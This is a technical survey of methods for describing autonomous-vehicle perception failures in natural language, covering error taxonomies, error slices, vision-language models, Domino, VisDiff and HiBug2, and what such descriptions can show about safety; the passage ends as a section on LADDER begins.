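# Describing perception failures in natural language: methods, tests, and use in safety assurance and autonomous-vehicle incident reports

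## What a description of a perception failure is, and what it can claim

Perception is the part of an automated driving system that uses sensor data to detect and classify the objects around the vehicle and to estimate their positions and motion. A perception failure is an error in this output, such as a missed cyclist or a truck reported on an empty road. A failure description is a sentence or short text that states what one failure consists of or what a group of failures has in common.

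Engineers usually summarise a detector's errors in a score, but a reader cannot tell from the score which objects the detector misses or when. Models trained on images and text together can now describe these errors in words. However, a sentence such as "bicycles partly hidden by a person are missed" can be read as a description of particular images, a claim about how often the error occurs, an explanation of its cause, or a warning about the vehicle. Evidence that supports one of these readings may not support another at all.

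### What goes into a perception system and what comes out

Driverless vehicles often combine several kinds of sensor. At Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, lidar (a laser scanner) measures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras capture the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speeds and detects objects through rain, fog or dust, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that one component fuses the three streams over time and outputs objects, semantic information and embeddings (lists of numbers for later components to use). Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes this as breaking the scene into dozens of separate things, such as vehicles, pedestrians, fire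 hydrants and traffic cones.

Each object has a short record. *CLIFE* (2026), which presents a roadside system for detecting pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, gives a typical format: a track identifier, a class, a confidence score and a box. The track identifier links the same object from one frame to the next. The box is a rectangle in pixels for the camera and a three-dimensional block in metres for the lidar. A record might be "track 17, bicycle, confidence 0.82, 14 metres ahead, 2 metres to the left".

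Some systems have no such list. A pure end-to-end network turns pixels into steering commands, and Waymo warns that this makes it hard for engineers to see how the network reached a decision. If the network misses a bicycle, the failure shows up only in how the vehicle drives.

### Kinds of perception failure

Engineers decide whether a record is wrong by comparing it with a box that a person has drawn around the real object. The standard measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Shifting a square box sideways by half its width lowers the IoU from 1 to one third.

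*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for analysing detection errors, uses this measure to sort every error into one of six types. Its default thresholds are 0.5 for a match and 0.1 for background.

| Kind of failure | Rule |
|---|---|
| Missed object | No prediction matches the real object, and no class or position error accounts for it |
| False object | The predicted box has an IoU of 0.1 or less with every real object |
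| Wrong class | IoU of at least 0.5 with a real object of another class |
| Wrong position | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with a real object of the right class |
| Wrong class and position | IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 with a real object of another class |
| Duplicate | A good match, but a higher-scoring box has already claimed the object |

Different kinds of perception failure affect driving differently. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US standards agency NIST, connects false objects with needless braking, missed objects with a failure to react, and position errors with misjudged distances. It also connects tracking errors with misreading how others are moving, especially at intersections. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) includes two contrasting cases from recorded drives. In one, the first pass of perception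 missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open trunk, and the planned action was to maintain speed. In the other, an oversized bounding box around some distant vehicles led to unnecessary hard braking.

Whether an object counts as "missed" depends on the rule for matching detections to real objects. Researchers who work with three-dimensional boxes often match them by the distance between centres instead of by IoU. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) set the limit at 2 metres and point out that an object placed 2.1 metres off then counts as missed, although a real planner could cope with the error. A careful description therefore specifies whether "bicycles are missed" means that the system didn't detect them at all or that it put them in slightly the wrong place.

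### How a failure comes to light

The most direct way to find failures is to run the system on human-labelled images and list the mismatches. *LFA* (2026) uses a simple version of this method, which marks a whole frame as an error if any labelled object has no matching prediction. The criterion is this strict because an average over classes can hide a single missed object.

Human labels also have gaps. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues had annotators recheck four well-known datasets. This raised the number of labelled objects by 60% on KITTI, a set of street scenes, and by 40% on COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Part of the KITTI increase came from regions that the original annotators had deliberately left out. Most of the extra objects were also small. When the team counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators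 largely agreed, the missing labels on KITTI came to 2.4% of the original total. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), a study of six companies and four research institutes, lists 18 recurring types of annotation error, from wrong class labels to poorly synchronised sensors.

The gaps matter here because the new labels were mainly for small, occluded or crowded objects, and a bicycle half hidden by a person is occluded. If the annotator skipped the bicycle, the evaluation counts a correct detection as a false positive and doesn't record a miss as an error.

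Labels are also expensive, and a vehicle on the road has none. The model's own confidence can be used instead. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), which selects sentences to describe the images a model handles badly, uses confidence to split images into easy and hard ones when there are no labels. But *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida, 2026) notes that low confidence does not show that a prediction is wrong. A description based on confidence alone may therefore cover images on which the model's predictions were correct despite low confidence.

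Low confidence is a poor sign that a detector has missed an object, because a missed object may leave no candidate box and so no low score to notice. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested how well various signals pick out the frames in which a lidar detector had missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. They scored each signal by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Low confidence scored 0.436, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, and among more objects there is usually one that the detector scores very highly. Their best monitor, which used the detector's internal activity over four frames, scored 0.704. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, it also raised an alarm on 76% of the frames without one.

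Disagreement between outputs can also signal a perception failure. If the lidar detects something solid where the camera pipeline reports open road, or a pedestrian disappears from the output for two frames and then returns, one of the conflicting outputs must be wrong. Vassilev and colleagues compared models instead of sensors. They ran five image detectors on the same approach to a stop sign and treated the spread of their probabilities as a sign of fragile perception. All five were trained on the same dataset, COCO, so they would have agreed wherever they shared a blind spot.

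Finally, some failures are found through the vehicle's behaviour. After a crash or an intervention by a human operator, someone reviews the logs. Even without such an event, Waymo uses an automated evaluator, the Critic, to flag poor driving in its logs, and it also draws on feedback from riders and communities. These methods find failures with visible effects. If the system misses a bicycle on the far pavement and the bicycle never comes near the vehicle's path, the driving is unaffected and these methods don't find the failure.

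No method can describe a failure that none of these routes has caught. A collection of descriptions therefore covers only the failures that somebody had the means to find, and a condition's absence from it is weak evidence that the system copes with that condition. For example, in *GH-ESD*, a method from Apple for finding and describing groups of detection errors, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) could neither confirm nor reject the candidate description "cars occluded severely by trees" because their data contained too few such cars.

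### Slices, and models that match sentences to images

A slice is a subset of the data that shares a property a person can name, such as "pedestrians at night". An error slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. Zhang and colleagues give the usual definition. Let ℓ(u) be the error on a case u, for instance 1 for a missed bicycle and 0 for a detected one. The slice S is an error slice if

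mean of ℓ(u) over S − mean of ℓ(u) over all cases > τ,

where τ is a margin that the analyst picks. Csurka and colleagues apply the same test to sentences: a sentence describes a failure mode if the model's average performance on the images it fits falls short of the overall average by more than a set margin. A larger margin leaves fewer and more severe descriptions.

A person can decide which images a sentence fits when there are a few dozen, but for a million, researchers use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Some of these models answer questions about an image or write a caption for it. Others, of which CLIP is the best known, turn images and sentences into vectors in a shared embedding space, where closer vectors represent more similar meanings. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how CLIP is trained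 on pairs of images and captions. The training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart.

Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose a photograph of a half-hidden bicycle has the vector (0.8, 0.6), the phrase "a bicycle behind a person" has (0.6, 0.8), and the phrase "an empty motorway" has (0.8, −0.6). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine similarity is just the sum of the products. It is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 for the photograph and the bicycle phrase, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × (−0.6) = 0.28 for the photograph and the motorway phrase.

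Actual scores between images and text are much lower. Csurka and colleagues found an average score of about 0.17 between their sentences and images, and counted a sentence as relevant if it scored above 0.25. They attribute the low scores to a known gap between the regions that images and texts occupy in the space.

A wrong sentence can also get a high score. "A bicycle partly hidden by a person" and "a person partly hidden by a bicycle" use the same words, and CLIP-style models are poor at telling such pairs apart. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews the evidence. These models do only slightly better than chance on Winoground, a test in which they must match two images to two captions that differ only in word order. They are also unreliable on negation, counting and spatial relations, and failure descriptions for driving contain many spatial relations.

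### Four claims behind one sentence

Zhang and colleagues list "bicycle partially occluded by a person" as one of the patterns in which detectors fail. The corresponding full sentence, "detectors miss bicycles partly hidden by a person", can express four different claims.

The weakest claim is fit, which means that the description is true of the images attached to it. In the bicycle example, each image must show a bicycle with a person in front of it, and the detector must have missed the bicycle. Someone can check this by looking at the images and the detector's output, or by having a vision-language model look and then checking a sample of its answers. Fit is easy to establish but implies little, because a description as general as "a street scene in daylight" might fit every one of those images just as well.

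The association claim is that the model fails more often where the description applies than elsewhere. Supporting this claim requires data on successes as well as failures. If a detector is tested on 1,000 labelled bicycles, 200 of them partly hidden by a person, and misses 80 of those 200 and 80 of the other 800, the miss rates are 40% and 10%, against 16% overall. With a margin of ten percentage points, the partly hidden bicycles form an error slice. If the detector had missed 320 of the other 800 instead, both miss rates would be 40% and there would be no association, although the 80 images of missed, partly hidden bicycles would be the same. Zhang and colleagues add that even a high error rate can mislead if the grouping is noisy, or if the vision-language model reported people in front of bicycles where there were none.

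The causal claim is that hiding the bicycle produces the miss, so changing how hidden it is would change the outcome. The counts above do not show this. Imagine that the detector misses half of all distant bicycles and none of the near ones, and that a person in front makes no difference. If 80% of the hidden bicycles are distant but only 20% of the others are, the miss rates are again exactly 40% and 10%. Running the detector again on the same scene with the person removed is an intervention that would separate the two explanations. Vassilev and colleagues did something close to this in CARLA, a driving simulator. A virtual car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour on the same road while they varied the weather and put objects in the way, including a tree, an ambulance and a pedestrian. Obstruction delayed recognition of the sign, and thicker fog made detection worse at every level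 of obstruction. Perception also got worse in a limited set of drives with a real vehicle, in line with the simulation.

A description is more useful when it identifies the exact condition suspected of causing the failure. *The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the sources of failure into the perceiving vehicle, the environment and the target, and then traces how they combine. In glare, for example, sunlight from the environment enters the vehicle's camera and saturates the image where the target should appear. When a bicycle is partly hidden by a person, the source of the failure might be the person's presence or only how little of the bicycle is visible. Replacing the person with a grey patch of the same outline would help distinguish the two, which would help a developer decide whether to collect more training images of people near bicycles.

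That leaves the safety claim: the failure matters, or after a repair no longer matters, to the risk posed by the whole vehicle. Here even a proven cause is only a beginning, because the same miss can be harmless or deadly. Kaul and colleagues express the difference as the braking that a missed object would demand. For a stationary object their equations reduce to

a = v² / (2(R − v·t)),

with v the vehicle's speed, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 10 metres per second, a bicycle standing 50 metres ahead calls for about 1.1 metres per second squared, a gentle slowing. At 10 metres it calls for about 7.1, which is emergency braking. On two large driving datasets, between 65% and 93% of the errors they examined, all of them on cars and trucks, fell below their thresholds for concern. Many of those above were doubtful as well: on one dataset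 roughly 90% of the missed cars with critical scores were not in the vehicle's path. The team recommends the scores for screening failures and explicitly not for certifying safety.

Whether a detection comes in time also depends on road conditions. Assuming a reaction time of one second, Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a vehicle travelling at 30 miles per hour needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 on wet. A system that detects the half-hidden bicycle at 40 metres therefore leaves enough room to stop only if the road is dry. The outcome also depends on systems other than perception. A cautious planner, for example, may slow down near a group of pedestrians whether or not the bicycle has been detected. Evidence for a safety claim therefore has to cover how often the situation arises, how the whole vehicle behaves in it and how bad the result can be. Developers set out this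 kind of argument in a safety case.

### One failure or a pattern

A description can cover a single failure, such as "The system missed the car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open trunk", or a pattern, such as "Bicycles partly hidden by a person are missed". Csurka and colleagues similarly distinguish explaining an error on a particular image from explaining a model's behaviour over a whole set.

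A description of a single failure can be completely accurate and still not support a claim of association, because one case doesn't give a failure rate. It can support a causal claim about that case if someone tests the cause. Suppose a system misses a car while a person is standing at its open trunk. If someone replays the scene without the person and the system detects the car, there is evidence that the person's presence caused the miss. Until then, we know only that the person was there. Readers tend to take such details for causes, so a writer who mentions the open trunk but not the low sun influences which cause they infer. A pattern of failures may hold across thousands of bicycles and still not explain the one crash under investigation, where the camera lens was dirty.

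Developers mostly want patterns, because they can use a pattern to decide which images to collect, label and train on next. The pattern needs to be specific enough to search for and true of the current model. Nakaya and colleagues note, in the context of data selection, that a language description does not update as the model changes during training, so annotators may label images that the detector already handles correctly. A failure description should therefore include the version of the model it applies to.

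A regulator usually starts with a particular event and looks for patterns afterwards, to judge whether the same thing will happen again across a fleet. Companies already have to report certain crashes, and an investigator wants to know which objects the perception system had registered, when and at what position, and what the vehicle then did. Williams argues that developers, regulators and the public need a common vocabulary for describing perception failures, with figures in place of vague assurances, and offers "detection probability drops to 90% in heavy rain" as a model statement. This is an association claim with a figure that a regulator could check against test data, but the regulator would still have to ask what happens on the road in the remaining 10% of cases.

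## Grouping failures first and then finding a sentence for each group

A test on a large dataset can reveal thousands of missed objects without showing what they have in common. One family of methods first groups similar images and then looks for words that describe each group. *HiBug2* (2025) calls this order "slice-then-tag". Zhang and colleagues reverse it and start from candidate descriptions.

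### Domino

*DOMINO* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method that both found such groups and described them in natural language. One motivating case was classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays. These can come to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, and then make errors on patients who have no drain. If the data don't record which patients had a drain, nobody can look up the error rate for those without one.

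Domino works in three steps. First, CLIP or a similar model turns every image into a vector. Second, a statistical model sorts the images into groups, using each image's vector z, its true label y and the classifier's prediction ŷ. It assumes that each group has a typical place in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions, and it chooses the groups that maximise

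Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(group j) · P(zᵢ | group j) · [P(yᵢ | group j) · P(ŷᵢ | group j)]^γ.

The exponent γ sets how much the errors affect the grouping. At γ = 0 only appearance matters, so missed and detected bicycles on the same street end up in the same group. A larger γ separates them, but the images within each group look somewhat less alike.

In the third step, Domino chooses a phrase to describe each group. It averages the vectors in the group, subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class, and picks from a prepared list the phrase whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. Without the subtraction, the phrase would often just name the class. Suppose the first entry of each vector measures how much an image resembles a bicycle, and the second measures how much of the object is hidden. If the group's average is (0.8, 0.5), the phrase "a bicycle", at (1, 0), scores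 0.8 and "partly hidden", at (0, 1), scores 0.5. Subtracting the average for all bicycles, (0.8, 0.1), leaves (0, 0.4), so "a bicycle" scores 0 and "partly hidden" scores 0.4.

To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases with known answers. In each, a classifier did badly on a slice for one of three reasons: the slice was rare in training, the classifier had learned to rely on something that usually accompanies the target, or many labels in the slice were wrong. Domino found the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On everyday photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first, out of thousands of phrases, in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the reason for the failure. Domino therefore missed most of the known weaknesses, and the team warned that such tools could give developers a false sense of security. *Detecting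 Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports that Domino's sample images alone do not make clear which concept sets a slice apart.

### What later methods changed

Domino can only return a phrase already on its list. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) instead used a generative model, GPT-5 mini, which receives a collage of ten images from a group and lists five things the images share. They also grouped the images without using the classifier's errors, so a group can contain both successes and failures, and then computed the classifier's accuracy in each group.

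On photographs of 93 dog breeds, their classifier was right 90% of the time. The description of one group began with "snow", and a manual check found snow in 94% of the group's images. The classifier's accuracy on that group was also 94%, so snow described the group but was not linked to failure. Accuracy was much lower, at 71%, in a group with cluttered backgrounds, low resolution and varied lighting. But that group had only 14 images, so the classifier got 10 right where its average rate would give 12 or 13. More than half of the test images did not fall into any group.

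The method was less informative on video, which is also the usual form of driving data. With 289 images of military vehicles taken from three videos, the groups mostly matched the individual videos. The classifier scored only 44% on the group that matched a low-quality video, but the generated description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting". These words could describe almost any picture, and they don't mention the poor image quality. *HiBug2* notes more generally that CLIP's vectors mix many properties, so the groups may not form around the property that matters for the task.

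In object detection, one street scene can contain twenty detected cars and one missed bicycle, so *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) groups individual errors instead of whole images. It cuts out each object along with a region twice its size, so that the vector also reflects the surroundings, and then groups the false and missed objects. A vision-language model answers set questions about each error, such as what the weather is like. A language model generates follow-up questions, writes an explanation of each error, and then condenses the explanations in each group into one.

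The resulting text reads like a causal claim because the models are prompted for the root cause, but neither model has access to the detector's internal workings. Six engineers who worked on driver assistance and automated driving tried the tool. They liked it overall, but two found the explanations could be superficial. Some explanations were also wrong. One explanation was that a dog detector had mistaken towels, pillows and furniture for parts of a dog. More likely, the towels and pillows had hidden part of the dog, or the detector had found only part of it.

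One engineer used the tool to test whether snow made the car detector worse. A search for snowy scenes returned five false detections and eight missed cars. Precision (the share of reported cars that were real) was 0.38 and recall (the share of real cars that the detector found) was 0.27, which implies three correct detections. The tool selects correct detections by how close they are to the errors in the embedding space, not by whether the scene has snow, so it may have left out many cars that the detector found in other snowy scenes. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the detector fails more often in snow.

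Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that all such descriptions come from a second model with no connection to the one under test. When they applied Domino's description step to a group of women whom a classifier had mistaken for men, it returned the keyword "man". Their method works on concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts, such as "medium size", and use them to predict the class. A developer can change one concept by hand and see how much the final prediction changes. In one group of land birds that the model mistook for waterbirds, it had wrongly predicted "medium size", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds.

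This gives more reason to think the description is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drove the model's output. However, developers need a model of this special kind and data labelled with the right concepts. An outside model such as CLIP can also group images more accurately. When Eyuboglu and colleagues grouped photographs by the tested classifier's internal activity instead of CLIP's vectors, the ten most typical images in a group matched the true slice nearly 15 percentage points less often. The gap was much smaller when the classifier relied on a misleading correlation, probably because its internal activity then recorded the misleading feature.

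### Language-based error explainability

Csurka and colleagues kept a prepared list of sentences, S, and call the task language-based error explainability. The right answers are the sentences that pass the margin test described earlier:

S*(β) = { s in S : ω(s) < ω(avg) − β },

where ω(s) is the model's average performance on the images that sentence s describes, ω(avg) its average on all the images, and β the margin. This is the association claim written as a formula.

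Their method tries to find these sentences in five steps:

1. Split the images into easy and hard ones by the model's confidence, or by its measured performance if there are labels.
2. Turn the images into CLIP vectors, cluster the easy and hard images separately, and average each cluster to get its centre.
3. Compute the similarity between every sentence and every centre.
4. For each hard cluster, find the nearest easy cluster and select sentences that suit the hard cluster better.
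5. Output all the sentences selected for any hard cluster.

Step 4 includes a contrast because a sentence can fit the hard images and the easy ones equally well. The nearest easy cluster should show similar content, so any remaining difference may be what makes the hard images hard. The team tried three ways to make this contrast, plus a baseline without one. The invented similarities below show how they differ when each keeps one sentence and counts a sentence as relevant if its similarity is above 0.25.

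| Sentence | Hard cluster | Nearest easy cluster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a city street" | 0.31 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| "taken at night" | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| "reflection on the road" | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| "a tunnel" | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

- **TopS**, the baseline, takes the sentence closest to the hard cluster: "a city street".
- **SetDiff** removes every sentence that is also relevant to the easy cluster, which leaves "reflection on the road".
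- **PDiff** takes the largest difference: "a tunnel", although this hardly fits the hard cluster.
- **FPDiff** takes the largest difference among the sentences relevant to the hard cluster: "reflection on the road".

Two of the team's metrics correspond to the fit and association claims. The coverage ratio is the share of images in a hard cluster that a selected sentence describes. The hardness ratio is the share of selected sentences that belong to S*(β). The team averages both over the hard clusters. It also reports what share of S*(β) the method found and how much the output overlaps with S*(β).

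### Results on street scenes

For street scenes, Csurka and colleagues tested a model that assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. The model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of images taken in clear daylight in 50 European cities. The test images came from WildDash 2, which covers many difficult conditions; IDD, recorded on Indian roads; and ACDC, recorded in fog, rain or snow, or at night. The team wrote 148 sentences, selected three for each of 15 hard clusters, and set β to a fifth of the standard deviation of the model's scores.

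No variant was best on every dataset and measure. TopS had the best coverage, as expected, but few of its sentences on IDD were related to failures. SetDiff was best at finding such sentences on IDD, and FPDiff was at or near the top on WildDash 2. On ACDC, TopS had the highest hardness ratio, and PDiff found the largest share of the correct answers. The table shows whether three of the sentences met the margin on each dataset and which variants selected them.

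| Sentence | WildDash 2 | IDD | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "taken at night" | Met; all four | Met; all but TopS | Met; TopS only |
| "taken in a foggy weather" | Met; SetDiff only | Met; none | Not met; all four |
| "taken in a rainy weather" | Met; all but SetDiff | Met; none | Not met; all but SetDiff |

On ACDC, the methods selected "foggy" and "rainy" for clusters that did show fog and rain, but the model's performance on foggy or rainy images was not below the ACDC average by the required margin. The sentences were true of the hard images, which supports a fit claim but not an association claim, so a developer who took fog and rain as the conditions to fix would have been misled. Both conditions fell only slightly short of the margin, and the team suggests treating them as less severe false positives.

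The result also depends on the comparison group. ACDC's average covers fog, rain, snow and night, so the result does not show that the model performs as well in fog as in clear daylight. On WildDash 2 and IDD, the same model did perform worse in fog by the required margin. A claim that a condition is associated with failure should therefore include the comparison group.

The sentence "taken at night" shows the opposite error. The model was worse at night on ACDC, but the three contrasting variants dropped the sentence because the nearest easy clusters also contained night images. When the team split the images by measured performance instead of confidence, these variants recovered the night sentences but lost others that also met the margin, such as "with motion blur".

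The right answers are also unreliable. Computing ω(s) requires deciding which images a sentence describes. For the street scenes, Csurka and colleagues asked two vision-language models and accepted a match only if both answered yes. Against human labels on WildDash 2, this procedure recognised 38% of the true matches and wrongly accepted 9.5% of the false ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 images contain a bus, the procedure marks about 38 of them and about 86 images without a bus, so the average for "bus" would mostly reflect images without one. The test covered sentences about objects, and the models may be better or worse at recognising fog. Even so, a condition that narrowly misses the margin, as fog did, could meet it with better labels.

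### How the list limits the description

A method that selects from a list can't describe a failure that the list doesn't cover. If the list contains "an image with bike on the road" and nothing about what hides the bike, the output can at best point to bicycles. Csurka and colleagues showed this on WildDash 2 by replacing their handwritten list with one made from the names of 74 labelled classes. Only five of the new sentences met the margin: those about tunnels, bridges, traffic lights, buses and snow. The new list had no sentence for night or motion blur, although both had met the margin with the handwritten list.

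A longer list creates different problems. GPT-3.5 produced 1,016 sentences for the same task, including one about images taken in "pajama weather" and many near-synonyms, such as "mesmerizing moonlight" and "spellbound starlight". If the model being tested does badly at night, all of these near-synonyms count as right answers, so a method limited to three sentences per cluster appears to miss most of them. The team suggests captioning the test images and building the list from the captions, but considers this prohibitively expensive, and it would have to be repeated for every new dataset.

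### Describing the difference between two sets

Set-difference captioning dispenses with the list. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, define the task as follows: given image sets A and B, write a description that is true more often of A than of B. Their method, VisDiff, has a proposer and a ranker. The proposer captions 20 random images from each set and asks GPT-4 how the two groups of captions differ. It repeats this with new samples to collect more candidates. The ranker then checks each candidate y against all the images, in principle by computing

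score(y) = mean of v(x, y) over A − mean of v(x, y) over B,

where v(x, y) measures how well y describes image x. In practice VisDiff uses CLIP similarity for v and measures by AUROC how well it separates A from B. It discards candidates whose difference is not statistically significant.

The team tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. When the difference was obvious, such as dogs versus cats in a park, its first answer scored 88%, with half marks for partly right answers. For subtle differences, such as people practising yoga versus meditating in the mountains, its first answer scored 61%, and the best of its first five scored 80%. *ImageSet2Text* (2025) later gave the proposer a structured summary of each whole set instead of a few captions, and did better in five of six comparisons.

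The choice of A and B determines what the output means. If A contains a model's failures and B its successes, a description that is true more often of A than of B describes a condition under which the model fails more often than average. In the earlier example of 1,000 bicycles, 50% of the missed bicycles were partly hidden by a person, compared with 14% of the detected ones.

Dunlap and colleagues used this split on the image classifiers ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. For A, they took the images that both models got wrong. One of the two top descriptions was "people interacting with objects", which they checked separately, using an object detector to find images with people. ResNet-50 was right on 67.2% of images with people and 70.0% of those without, and ResNet-101 on 68.8% and 72.3%. The comparison covered only classes with roughly equal numbers of images with and without people, so the mix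 of classes is less likely to explain the gap. The association holds but is small, and a developer who required a margin of five percentage points would reject it. The check also tested only whether people were present, not whether they were interacting with anything.

### Differences between driving datasets

In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets*, Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to road scenes. They compared objects rather than whole street images, because a description of a whole image tends to overlook individual road users. They cut out each pedestrian or vehicle with some of its surroundings, marked it with a red box and compared sets of these cut-outs, usually of a single class. Newer vision-language models accept many images at once, so the proposer can work from the images instead of captions.

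Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, has 320 pairs of image sets. The images in 180 pairs come from web searches, and those in the other 140 come from three driving datasets. A language model marks the answers, and it gave the same mark as a human on 80% of more than 1,000 examples. With the images-only proposer, the first answer scored 73% on the web images, 64% on driving images that the team had sorted with CLIP, and 56% on driving images it had sorted by human labels. Many of the label-based differences, such as the one between a parked car and a stopped car with a driver inside, are hard even for people to see. Driving images are also often small, dark or blurred.

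Truetsch and colleagues mixed other images into both sets to imitate rare differences, such as the 42 ambulances among the 784,444 labelled vehicles in the nuImages dataset. Accuracy held until the added images made up about half of each set, then dropped quickly, and no method was reliable when the difference was very rare. A sample of 20 vehicles from nuImages would almost never include an ambulance, so the proposer would have nothing to describe.

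The team also shuffled the two sets together completely, so that no real difference remained. A faster version without a ranker still returned the original difference in 35% of cases. Each shuffled set contained both kinds of image, and the model described them as a difference between the sets.

A correctly described difference between two groups may have nothing to do with failure. For example, the team imagined a company expanding its fleet from Boston to Singapore and compared pedestrians recorded in the two cities. They could support all of the top eight descriptions with dataset labels or outside evidence such as public statistics. Five of the eight concerned construction work, including "people wearing work vests", and another was "people wearing t-shirts", which fits Singapore's warmer climate. Several had an AUROC of only about 0.54, so they described a slight shift in the mix of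 pedestrians and could not be used to tell which city a pedestrian was recorded in.

This comparison did not use a detector. It gives the company a reason to test detection of construction workers, who may have been rare in the training data, but it does not show that the system misses them. To find out whether it does, the company would have to run its detector on the Singapore images and compare the pedestrians it missed with those it found.

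## Proposing descriptions first and then checking them against the errors

A developer can also start with descriptions of possible failures. A language model or an expert proposes conditions under which a detector might fail, a vision-language model marks the images or objects that meet each condition, and a program compares the error rates. *HiBug2* calls this order "tag-then-slice". Each group of images or objects has a description from the start, so nobody has to guess afterwards what its members share.

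This order also makes it easier to find out that a description is wrong. A description written beforehand, such as "the detector misses bicycles at night", can turn out to be false, whereas one written to summarise fifty failures will usually fit them, whatever the detector does elsewhere. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that explanations of a model's inner workings help with debugging only if evidence could in principle disprove them. Like a prepared list, this method covers only conditions that a person or a language model has thought of.

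Experts can help propose descriptions. *VibE* (Yuan, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Apple that lets developers browse a model's errors and review groups suggested by the software. In the methods below, a language model proposes most of the descriptions.

### Combinations of tags

HiBug, the predecessor of HiBug2, uses a language model to propose attributes of the main object, such as clothing or age, and then tags every image for each attribute. The tags were often inconsistent. For a model that estimates people's poses, the age tags included "young", "teens" and "12", so similar people could end up in different groups.

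The HiBug2 team interviewed engineers and concluded that errors have two main sources: gaps and biases in the data, and conditions that make the task inherently hard, such as occlusion. HiBug2 finds attributes related to the data by prompting GPT to describe how pairs of images from the dataset differ. It finds the hard conditions by prompting GPT to list what might make an object difficult to locate. The attributes cover the main object, the background and the image as a whole. GPT then drafts a list of tags for each attribute, extends the list using part of the data, and tags every image.

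A slice is a combination of tags, such as "partly hidden, at night, cluttered background". With n attributes of m tags each, the number of combinations of up to k attributes is

C(n,1)·m + C(n,2)·m² + … + C(n,k)·mᵏ,

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i attributes from n. For 30 attributes with four tags each, there are 120 single tags, 6,960 pairs and 259,840 triples.

Adding a tag to a slice cannot add images to it. If only eight images show a bicycle at night, at most eight can show a bicycle at night in rain. HiBug2 therefore drops every slice with fewer than ten images, along with all the narrower slices inside it, and builds triples only from the remaining pairs. This made the search about 115 times faster than brute force for three attributes and 510 times faster for four.

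Error rates don't follow the same rule. A detector can do well on bicycles at night and badly on the few that are also in the rain, so the search can't use a low error rate as a reason to skip a slice. HiBug2 waits until the end to remove slices on which the model does better than on the broader slice that contains them, since the extra tag is then unrelated to the errors.

The list of error slices is still very long. The team tested four detectors on 2,481 KITTI images of cars and pedestrians, and counted a three-tag slice as an error slice if its average IoU was at least 0.2 below the overall average. CO-DINO had the fewest error slices, at 2,014, and YOLOv8 had 4,808. The worst tenth of the slices overlapped by 86% on average between detectors, which the team attributes to difficulties inherent in the task.

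These thousands of slices reflect a smaller number of faults. When the team retrained an image classifier on examples from one slice, the classifier's accuracy also rose on slices that shared a tag with that one. Some slices may also look weak only by chance. If a detector misses 16% of all bicycles whatever the conditions, it will miss four or more in a random slice of ten about 6% of the time, which puts its miss rate there more than 20 percentage points above its average. Among 1,000 such slices, about 60 would look like weaknesses. Wrong tags are another source of error.

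HiBug2 also proposes slices that the test data may not cover. It takes a known error slice and replaces one tag with the most similar tag of the same attribute, as measured by CLIP. Across 40 object-detection slices, half about cars and half about pedestrians, YOLOv8 performed 64.6% worse than it did overall. A developer could use the proposed slices to decide which images to collect next, but each one remains a guess until there are images to test it on.

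### Hypotheses drawn from captions

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) has the language model work from text about the images instead of asking it for a fixed set of attributes. The method looks for features that are present when an image classifier succeeds and absent when it fails.

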